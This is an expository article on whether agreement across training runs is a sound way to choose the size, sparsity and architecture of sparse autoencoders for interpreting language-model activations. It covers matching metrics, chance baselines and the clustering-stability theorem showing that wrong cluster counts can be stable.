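# Is stability a valid criterion for choosing interpretability decompositions?

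## What is being chosen, and why does stability look like a good guide?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, often by studying its activations. When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is the token's activation at that layer. People can't tell what the vector represents by looking at the numbers, so researchers split activations into simpler parts, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained to do this.

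Before training a decomposition, researchers must choose how many parts it may learn, how many of these can be active at once, and which of several designs to use. They have no known correct answers to check these choices against. One suggestion is to train each candidate several times from different random starts and keep the most stable setting, meaning the one whose results agree best across runs. Statisticians tried the same idea much earlier for choosing the number of clusters in a dataset, and had considerable trouble with it.

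### More concepts than neurons

Inspecting single neurons, the individual entries of the vector, is the obvious approach, but it mostly disappoints because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this happening in small artificial networks but noted that it was very unclear what carries over to real ones. Because the directions overlap, reading along one also picks up some of whatever lies along its neighbours, which is tolerable only while few concepts are present at a time (Shi, Li and colleagues, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

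On this picture, an activation is a weighted sum of directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for countries, North America, words starting with C, and nouns. The directions that actually generated the data are its true features. For a language model, nobody knows what the true features are, how many there are, or, strictly speaking, whether the picture is right. Researchers can check a result against the true features only in synthetic data, where they pick the directions themselves.

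### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write out in full, the computation and the training loss are:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

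$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, and a latent "fires" on an input when its entry is above zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions, and together they make up the dictionary. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity, which is the sum of the entries of $z$ times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Many papers call latents "features", which makes it easy to confuse them with the true features they may or may not match.

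*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose red points along (1, 0), green along (−0.5, 0.87) and blue along (−0.5, −0.87), so the three arrows are 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that the SAE uses these arrows as both its dictionary and the rows of its encoder, and has no biases. A green of strength 2 produces the activation (−1, 1.73). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each arrow, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns twice the green arrow, which equals the original activation. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty on activity.

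When red occurs at strength 2 together with green at strength 1, the activation is (1.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only red fires. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which omits green and has a squared error of 0.75. The SAE fails on this input even though its dictionary is correct, because the interference from red exactly cancels green.

### Three settings and no obvious values

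Dictionary size is the number of latents, and researchers choose it. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million on activations from GPT-4. These numbers are not counts of anything in the model. Shi and colleagues note that even the makers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, warn against reading 30 million latents as 30 million features.

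L0 is the average number of latents that fire per input. Values between 20 and 200 are typical.

Architecture is the design of the SAE, above all the rule for which latents fire. The main ones are:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the version above, where L0 is whatever results from the chosen $\lambda$.
- Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly, and apply the penalty only to the firing.
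- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each input, which fixes L0 at $k$.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that one token can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent and penalise the number that fire, though hitting a particular L0 takes costly tuning, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points out.
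- Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to rebuild the activation without the latents outside it.

### Why the training loss cannot choose

An SAE's error generally falls when it has more latents or can use more of them at once. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error, as one would elsewhere in machine learning, therefore favors the largest SAE one can train, with as many active latents as one will accept. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error in TopK SAEs on GPT-4, scaled so that always guessing the average activation scores 1. With $k = 32$ active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Keeping the smaller dictionary and raising $k$ to 128 gives about 0.34. Held-out data, the usual remedy for oversized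 models, helps little, since SAE training often uses each activation only once and the training error is already close to the error on new data. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, changing $\lambda$ also changes the loss itself, so total losses at different values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable.

Lower error may not come with better latents, as the colour example shows. If only one latent can fire, adding a fourth that points straight at the mixture of red and green cuts the error on that input from 0.75 to zero. Yet the new latent stands for "twice as much red as green", which is not one of the three things that generated the data. If we kept adding latents, every possible mixture would end up with its own. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly and be of no interest. Raising $k$ causes a different problem.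 With two latents active, three arrows 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point in the plane (given an encoder good enough to find the coefficients), and so can the same three arrows turned by any angle, so the error no longer helps us find the direction for red.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that choosing by reconstruction error can reject the correct dictionary. They built synthetic data from 50 true features, with 11 active on average, and compared two SAEs restricted to an L0 of 5. One used the true features as its dictionary, and the other learned its dictionary by ordinary training. The trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one, because it had blended features that tend to occur together and so fit more into each latent.

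Reconstruction is also an unreliable guide for comparing architectures. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than others on the usual measures of sparsity and error, but substantially better on tests of whether separate concepts get separate latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data with known true features, Matryoshka SAEs likewise matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction, which suggests that the earlier result was not just a quirk of the tests.

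### Same data, different latents

If the loss leaves this much open, two training runs might well learn different features, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that they do in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Because latents come in no particular order, they paired each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was at least 0.7 in both.

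For SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of the latents from one run had a close counterpart in another. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

The cut-off of 0.7 does not seem to create the effect, because the similarities fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. At least some unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict when it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to odd characters inside longer words.

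Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training problem, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), so the starting point determines which one a run reaches. They concluded, in both the 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR in 2026, that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations and not a complete list of the features a model uses. This matters for safety because some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and check that none was dangerous, and a list that changes by more than half with the seed is a poor basis for that check.

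Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has learned the same latents as another SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and generally very close to it at 50 million, even though most of the latents were still different.

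### What agreement between runs could show

The case for stability starts from the fact that two training runs are unlikely to find the same direction by chance. Activations in Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so a similarity of 0.7 is about nineteen standard deviations above the mean. Chance agreement is likelier than this suggests, because activations cluster in some parts of the space and real latents are therefore not random directions. Still, an accident of one run's starting weights should not recur in a run with unrelated starting weights, so when both arrive at the same direction, something they have in common must have led them there.

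This is a good argument, but people use it to support three different claims: that stability is desirable for reproducible science, that it is evidence a latent is real, and that the most stable setting is the right one.

Reproducibility is the easiest reason to accept for valuing stability. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the field should prioritize stability, points out that interpreting a dictionary takes a lot of work, and that unstable latents force researchers to repeat it after every training run. Findings built on such latents are also hard to replicate. These problems would exist even if a dictionary were only a convenient convention, so they aren't evidence that a stable dictionary is true of the model. If every laboratory used the same seed and data order, their dictionaries would match perfectly, but nobody would know any more about the model.

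Whether stability is evidence that a latent is real has to be asked of each latent separately. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. The average was about 0.75, far above the Llama figure. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. A latent may recur because of a true feature of the model, a tendency of the training method, or starting points that were less independent than they looked. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes shared starting points in Archetypal SAEs, which build their dictionaries from averages of data points and had a reputation for stability. When the runs share the same set of points, their dictionaries are identical before training begins.

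The main question below is whether the most stable setting is the right one. Supporting that claim requires much more evidence. It involves comparing whole dictionaries that differ in size, sparsity or design, and treating higher average agreement as the sign of a better choice. Song and colleagues propose using stability this way. They argue that reconstruction cannot be used to pick $k$ for a TopK SAE because it always improves as $k$ rises, whereas stability should peak at the right value and fall when $k$ is too large or too small. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, they kept the configuration of each architecture that had the highest agreement across three runs.

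Even if every stable latent were a true feature, the most stable setting could still be the wrong one, because a setting can score well by learning only what is easy to find. An SAE with a single latent would probably learn much the same dominant direction every time it was trained, but no one would call it the right description of a language model. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents and as they raised $k$. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), agreement rose with more training data at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ but stayed near zero throughout at $k = 256$. Choosing settings by stability would therefore favour small dictionaries and few active latents. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in use already have too few active latents, based on synthetic data with known features and tests on real models.

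## How is stability measured?

Most measures of stability follow a procedure that *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes for clustering. The researcher picks a setting, such as the number of clusters, and fits the model several times, changing something about the data or the training each time. They then match the parts of each pair of results, score how well the two agree, and average the scores over all pairs. They repeat this for each setting and keep the one with the best average. The researcher has to decide what to change, how to match and how to score, and any of these decisions can affect which setting is chosen.

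### Clusterings

A clustering gives every data point one of $K$ labels. Von Luxburg defines the instability of a clustering algorithm as the average distance between its results on two samples, $S_n$ and $S'_n$, each with $n$ points from the same source:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(K,n) = \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(\mathcal{C}_K(S_n),\, \mathcal{C}_K(S'_n)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_K(S_n)$ is the clustering of the sample into $K$ groups, and $d$ is some distance between clusterings. Theorists usually prefer the minimal matching distance, which is the share of points on which two clusterings disagree after the best possible renaming $\pi$ of the labels:

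$$d_{\mathrm{MM}}(\mathcal{C},\mathcal{C}') = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{C}(X_i) \neq \pi(\mathcal{C}'(X_i))\}$$

Suppose one run labels six points 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and another labels them 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 3. As written, the labels match only on the last point. Because the labels are arbitrary, we can rename the second run's 2 as 1, its 3 as 2 and its 1 as 3. The runs then disagree only on the last point, so the distance between them is 1/6.

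Comparing two runs on different samples also requires a common set of points with labels from both runs. This is easy for clusters with centres, since each new point can take the label of the nearest centre.

### Matching latents

An SAE does not put each input into a single group, so most studies compare the decoder directions of two SAEs instead. The simplest score is the best-match cosine. For each latent in dictionary $A$, find the most similar latent in $A'$, and average these similarities over all $m$ latents:

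$$\mathrm{best}(A \to A') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i, a'_j)$$

Several latents in $A$ may have the same best match. One-to-one matching forbids this by giving each latent a partner of its own, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. PW-MCC is the average similarity under that pairing. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper, define it as:

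$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs. GT-MCC uses the same formula with the true features in place of $A'$. If the two dictionaries differ in size, the unpaired latents in the larger one do not count. One comparison with 65,536 latents took a few hours.

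The absolute value in the formula comes from independent component analysis, where a direction and its opposite are interchangeable. In an SAE whose activations cannot be negative, two latents with opposite directions still score 1, even though one adds a vector that the other subtracts. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign in their matching, which seems better for such SAEs.

A small example shows how the two matching rules can differ. Let $A$ contain (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let $B$ contain (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarities are:

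| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The best-match cosines for the latents in $A$ are 1, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.93. Starting from $B$ gives the same three numbers. One-to-one matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, which leaves $a_2$ paired with $b_2$ at 0.36 and lowers the average to 0.79. With a cut-off of 0.7, every latent has a counterpart under best-match cosine, but only two in three do under one-to-one matching. The two runs share two directions and differ in the third. Best-match cosine misses this difference because each remaining latent happens to lie near a direction the other run found.

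The two rules seldom disagree this much in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of common latents with either rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of matches from the two rules and found an overlap of 0.978 (the number of matches in both sets divided by the number in at least one). One likely reason is that near-duplicates within a dictionary are rare, at least in the SAEs studied in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

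### Averages, cut-offs and probabilities

A PW-MCC of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a partner at 0.8, or that four fifths of the latents are identical across runs and the rest have nothing in common. Many studies therefore report the share of latents whose match exceeds a cut-off, usually 0.7. This cut-off is fairly loose, since two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, and the part of one that lies along the other has only half of its squared length. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, the share of stable latents fell for every type of SAE they tried, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. The ranking of settings may be more trustworthy than any one percentage.

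Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion also uses the encoders. For this criterion, Ghosh and colleagues report the share of latents for which the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and the smaller share that also passes the cut-off.

The choice of criterion can reverse a comparison. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with and without a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and compared three seeds:

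| | Best-match cosine | Best match above 0.7 | Shared under the strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| With weight penalty | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

The penalty makes the SAEs look less stable by the first two measures and about seven times more stable by the third. Anyone choosing between these two settings by stability alone would first have to decide which measure to use.

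All of these scores describe whole dictionaries. To estimate the reappearance probability of a single latent, Gerasimov and colleagues take one SAE as the anchor, compare it with $N$ others, and count how often latent $i$ has a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(a_i, a_j^{(r)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big\}$$

With 96 runs, $N$ is 95. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in 91 or more of the other runs, and unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it has a match in four or fewer. In their main experiment on GPT-2, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents equals the average share of latents matched in a comparison with another run, so the method also gives the dictionary score.

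Few researchers can do 96 runs for every setting. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* mostly uses three and calls a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other two. A latent that reappears 80% of the time would pass that test in 64% of cases, though it falls well short of the 95% standard. "Stable" therefore has rather different meanings in the two papers.

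Few runs also make the averages less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Five runs give ten pairs, but one odd run affects four of them. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) allows for this by leaving out one seed at a time and recalculating. In its experiment with five seeds on a very small language model, the seeds contributed a standard error of 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of comparison documents. Many studies of SAE stability use only three seeds, which provide little evidence for ranking settings with similar scores.

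### What changes between runs

Clustering researchers usually measure stability by changing the data. Von Luxburg lists random subsamples, added noise, random projections of high-dimensional data, and new data drawn from a fitted model. A very small subsample or a lot of noise may destroy the structure that the clustering should find, while a tiny change leaves the problem almost the same and produces what she calls "trivial stability". She adds that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice.

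Most SAE studies change only the starting weights between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, kept even the order of the data fixed. This isolates the effect of the starting weights but doesn't show whether training on another sample of text would give the same latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also fixed the order, lists this as a limitation, and suggests that it makes latents easier to match.

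Changing the seed and changing the data test different things. If a training method always found the solution with the lowest loss, and that solution were unique, changing the seed would have no effect. Every dictionary size and every $k$ would then score perfectly, including the wrong ones. A seed-only test can distinguish between settings only because SAE training gets stuck at different solutions depending on the seed. Its results therefore depend partly on the optimiser, and a better optimiser could change them even if the data and model stayed the same.

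Trivial stability also occurs with SAEs, and the reported scores may not reveal it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs on a vision-language model with a new seed and a new data order, and found an average cosine of 0.93 between latents at the same position in the two dictionaries. For more than 99.5% of latents, the best match in the other run was at the latent's own position. Positions in a dictionary are arbitrary, so if the runs had started from independent weights, only about one of the 16,384 latents should have matched this way. The two runs almost certainly began from the same weights, in which case the 0.93 mainly shows that the latents did not move far during training.

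SAEs in a public collection can also share starting weights simply because of how the collection was built. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think this probably helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

### What chance would give

Stability scores can change with the number of parts, $K$, even when the data have no structure. Von Luxburg shows this with points spread evenly over a square, where instability rises with $K$. Picking the $K$ with the lowest raw instability would therefore favour small values whether or not the data support them.

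The usual correction is to divide the measured instability by the same algorithm's instability on structureless data. Researchers can make such data by shuffling each coordinate separately among the points, which keeps the range of values but destroys the clusters. Alternatively, they can cluster the real data and then shuffle the labels. They can also test whether the real data are significantly more stable than the structureless data, and choose the $K$ for which the difference is most significant. Von Luxburg was unsure how much normalisation matters. In her experience it often changed nothing, though she had not studied it thoroughly.

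For SAEs, by contrast, chance similarity rises with dictionary size. In 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match has an average cosine of about 0.11 among 512 other random directions and about 0.15 among 32,768. This makes larger dictionaries look slightly more stable, so chance cannot explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in them.

The chance level also depends on the number of dimensions, and it can be substantial in small models. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived it from the statistics of random unit vectors, and the predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values. For a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, with 128-dimensional activations, the best-match cosine eventually reached 0.73. That is 2.44 times chance, so chance must be about 0.30. For Pythia-410M, the scores were 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. These ratios are hard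 to compare across models, because when chance is 0.30, even two identical dictionaries score only 3.3 times chance.

The baseline has to include the same search for the best match as the real score, since even unrelated dictionaries score higher when only their closest pairs are compared. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a matched cosine of 0.724 against 0.034 for a random baseline. The baseline candidates were drawn at random, while those in the real score were chosen for their similarity, so the gap somewhat exaggerates the agreement.

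Random directions are also spread more evenly than the latents of a trained dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by rotating one of the two trained dictionaries as a whole, which preserves all the angles within it but breaks its relation to the other. No pair exceeded 0.7 after rotation, so crowding alone does not produce matches at that level.

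However, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and training may pull latents towards the high-variance directions whether or not they correspond to true features. A rotated dictionary no longer lines up with those directions, so rotation cannot measure how much agreement arises this way. Training new SAEs on structureless activations would be closer to the clustering correction, and Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar with an untrained GPT-2.

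Dead latents, which never fire, can lower the measured share of stable latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 69% of latents were dead at $k = 256$, and that excluding them raised the stable share from 3.4% to about 16%. This is still far below the 64% at $k = 64$, so dead latents explain only part of the difference. The fixed cut-off did not explain the rest, because a large gap remained when each $k$ had its own cut-off, set at the 95th percentile of a chance distribution. At most 15% of latents then matched at $k = 256$, compared with at least 66% at lower values of $k$.

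Leaving out dead latents can also mean comparing dictionaries of different effective sizes. In Jedryszek and Crook's language-model experiments, the weight penalty raised the share of live latents that met the strict criterion from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ it also reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would have learned similar ones. If so, the gain in stability comes mostly from the smaller dictionary.

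Reviving dead latents during training also complicates the measurement. Liu found that it raised the best-match cosine to 0.888 at epoch 10, which would have looked like excellent stability if training had stopped there. With further training, the score fell below that of runs without revival.

### Matching directions and matching behaviour

The minimal matching distance compares how two clusterings group the same points. A cosine between decoder directions uses no data, so it doesn't show whether two latents fire on the same inputs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* checked this for its stable latents. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, their activations had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their best match and at most 0.03 with those of the second-best match, so direction was a good guide to behaviour for these latents.

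Latents with similar decoder directions do not always have similar activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared decompositions of an image model across three seeds. One of them, MP-SAE, which selects its latents one after another, had a matched decoder cosine of 0.694, but the activations of the matched latents correlated at only 0.276. Pairing the latents by their activations raised the correlation only to 0.288, so poor matching was not the main reason it was low.

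Conversely, dictionaries can look alike in behaviour even when their directions are unrelated. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on networks that solve differential equations. The decoder directions matched across seeds at 0.265 to 0.270, hardly above the 0.255 for two random dictionaries, but each latent had a counterpart whose activations correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86 on average. This correlation has no chance baseline. The activations vary in only about three to five effective dimensions, so with 512 latents to choose from, a fairly good match might be easy to find.

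*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* measures stability entirely from activations. The distance between two latents is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the normalised average product of their activations, and latents with more activation energy get more weight. This weighting suits studies of most of what an SAE does, but it makes the score less sensitive to rare latents, which is a problem if those are the latents of interest.

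Two latents can fire together and still have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes reporting the number of matched pairs that pass a test on the model's output alongside the number with a high decoder cosine. On the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a reason for such tests. It reports results for SAEs trained on small transformers that themselves differed in seed. At the later layers, at least 98% of latents had a match above 0.5, but predictions about what individual components do failed to carry over from one transformer to another.

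Researchers have also begun to test the matching methods. Gerasimov and colleagues describe an anonymous 2026 benchmark that compares cosine matching with optimal transport, which can split one latent's match across several others. The benchmark evaluates matches by the effects of removing the paired latents or substituting one for the other.

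## Why can a wrong number of clusters be perfectly stable?

Even a flawless measure of agreement would not establish that the most stable setting is the right one. Theorists found that, with enough data, an ideal version of k-means, probably the best-known clustering method, is stable for almost any number of clusters, right or wrong.

K-means represents each of $K$ clusters by a centre and puts every point in the cluster of its nearest centre. Its loss, which this literature calls the risk, is the average squared distance from a point to the nearest centre:

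$$R(c_1,\dots,c_K)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{1\le j\le K}\|X-c_j\|^2\Big]$$

On a sample, the average is over the sampled points. The usual algorithm starts from $K$ guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The researcher has to choose $K$, because adding more parts lowers the loss, as it does with SAEs.

### Arbitrary merges and arbitrary splits

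Suppose the data form four equal clusters at the corners of a square. With $K=2$, the algorithm has to merge clusters, and it can cut the square vertically or horizontally. Neither cut is better, so the choice depends on random variation in the sample. With $K=5$, it has to split one of the four clusters, and which one it splits again depends on the sample. Only $K=4$ gives the same answer every time. This example, which von Luxburg uses to introduce the method, is the main reason people expect stability to find the right $K$.

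Ben-Hur, Elisseeff and Guyon (2002), in *A stability based method for discovering structure in clustered data*, turned the idea into a procedure. For each number of clusters $K$, they drew 100 pairs of random subsamples, each with 80% of the data, clustered both with a hierarchical method, and compared the labels of the points they shared. On measurements of 208 yeast genes from five known functional classes, the method recovered three of the classes and merged the other two, which overlapped heavily. On 400 artificial points from four bell-shaped clouds, the clusterings agreed closely at $K=4$ and varied widely from $K=5$ upwards.

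But the runs also agreed at $K=2$ and $K=3$. At $K=2$, almost every run separated the two upper clouds from the two lower ones, and agreement was at least as high as at the correct $K$. Ben-Hur and colleagues saw that this depended on the layout of the clouds. If the clouds had been better separated or more symmetrically arranged, no way of merging them would have been preferable. Ben-Hur and colleagues' rule was therefore to take the largest $K$ that is still stable, rather than the most stable $K$.

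*Stability-Based Model Selection* (Lange, Braun and colleagues, 2002) proposed choosing the most stable $K$. The method splits the data into two halves, clusters each, and uses the clustering of one half to predict labels for the other. It then computes the minimal matching distance between the predicted labels and those from the second half's own clustering, and chooses the $K$ with the smallest distance relative to random labelling. The journal version, *Stability-Based Validation of Clustering Solutions* (2004), describes this as minimising a classification risk, with the clustering algorithm supplying the labels. In a test with three clouds, the method correctly chose three clusters, but two were also fairly stable because the runs could consistently merge the two smaller clouds.

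### The 2006 theorem

In both experiments a wrong $K$ was stable because one wrong answer was clearly better than the others. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) proved that having one clearly best answer is enough for stability in general, for an algorithm that always returns the clustering with the lowest risk on its sample. The paper measures the distance $d$ between two clusterings as the probability that two randomly drawn points share a cluster in one but not in the other. An algorithm is stable if its instability under this distance goes to zero as the sample size $n$ grows.

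The theorem needs two conditions. Write $R_{\min}$ for the lowest risk that any clustering into $K$ groups achieves on the full distribution.

- **Unique minimiser.** There is a clustering $\mathcal{C}^*$ such that any clustering with nearly the lowest risk is nearly the same as $\mathcal{C}^*$. Formally, for every $\eta>0$ there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that $R(\mathcal{C})<R_{\min}+\varepsilon$ implies $d(\mathcal{C},\mathcal{C}^*)<\eta$.
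- **Risk convergence.** For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, once the sample is large enough, the algorithm's result $A(S)$ has a risk below $R_{\min}+\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1-\delta$. An earlier result of Ben-David's establishes this for ideal k-means on bounded data.

If both hold, instability goes to zero. The proof is short. Pick any small $\eta$ and $\delta$. Uniqueness supplies an $\varepsilon$ for this $\eta$, and risk convergence then ensures that, for large samples, $A(S)$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest risk except with probability $\delta$. So $A(S)$ lies within $\eta$ of $\mathcal{C}^*$ except with probability $\delta$, and since no distance exceeds 1,

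$$\mathbb{E}\,d(A(S),\mathcal{C}^*)\le \eta+\delta$$

Now take two independent samples. The distance between their clusterings cannot be longer than the detour through $\mathcal{C}^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(A(S_1),A(S_2))\le \mathbb{E}\,d(A(S_1),\mathcal{C}^*)+\mathbb{E}\,d(\mathcal{C}^*,A(S_2))\le 2(\eta+\delta)$$

Because $\eta$ and $\delta$ can be as small as we like, the instability must vanish.

The proof doesn't require $\mathcal{C}^*$ to match real groups in the data, only to score better than every clearly different clustering with the same number of clusters. If two of three clusters lie close together, the best solution for $K=2$ merges those two, and every large sample leads to the same merge. If the data consist of one big cluster and one small one, the best solution for $K=3$ may always split the big one. The proof also doesn't depend on the objects being clusterings, so it would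 cover a dictionary-learning method that met both conditions.

Ben-David and colleagues proved similar results for two versions of spectral clustering, which groups points using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from their similarities. All these results are for algorithms that find the global optimum. Ordinary k-means with random starts often stops at a local optimum instead, and its stability can behave quite differently.

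### Two intervals and three clusters

One of the paper's examples can be calculated by hand. The data are numbers spread evenly over two intervals, [0, 4] and [12, 16], so the sensible number of clusters is two. Suppose we ask for three instead.

One interval gets a single centre and the other gets two. The average squared distance from the midpoint of an evenly filled interval of length $L$ is $L^2/12$. This average is 4/3 for a whole interval of length 4, and 1/3 for each half when two centres share the interval. If each interval holds half the data, the risk is $0.5\times 4/3+0.5\times 1/3\approx 0.83$ whichever interval we split, so the centres (2, 13, 15) and (1, 3, 14) have the same risk.

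If a little of the data moves, so that the left interval holds 45% and the right 55%, splitting the right interval gives a risk of $0.45\times 4/3+0.55\times 1/3\approx 0.78$. Splitting the left gives $0.45\times 1/3+0.55\times 4/3\approx 0.88$.

| Share of data (left, right) | Risk of (2, 13, 15) | Risk of (1, 3, 14) | Result for $K=3$ in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Unstable |
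| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Stable, always splits the right interval |

Three is also the wrong number of clusters for the second dataset, which still consists of two evenly filled intervals with a wide gap between them. But the small imbalance breaks the tie, so the instability disappears.

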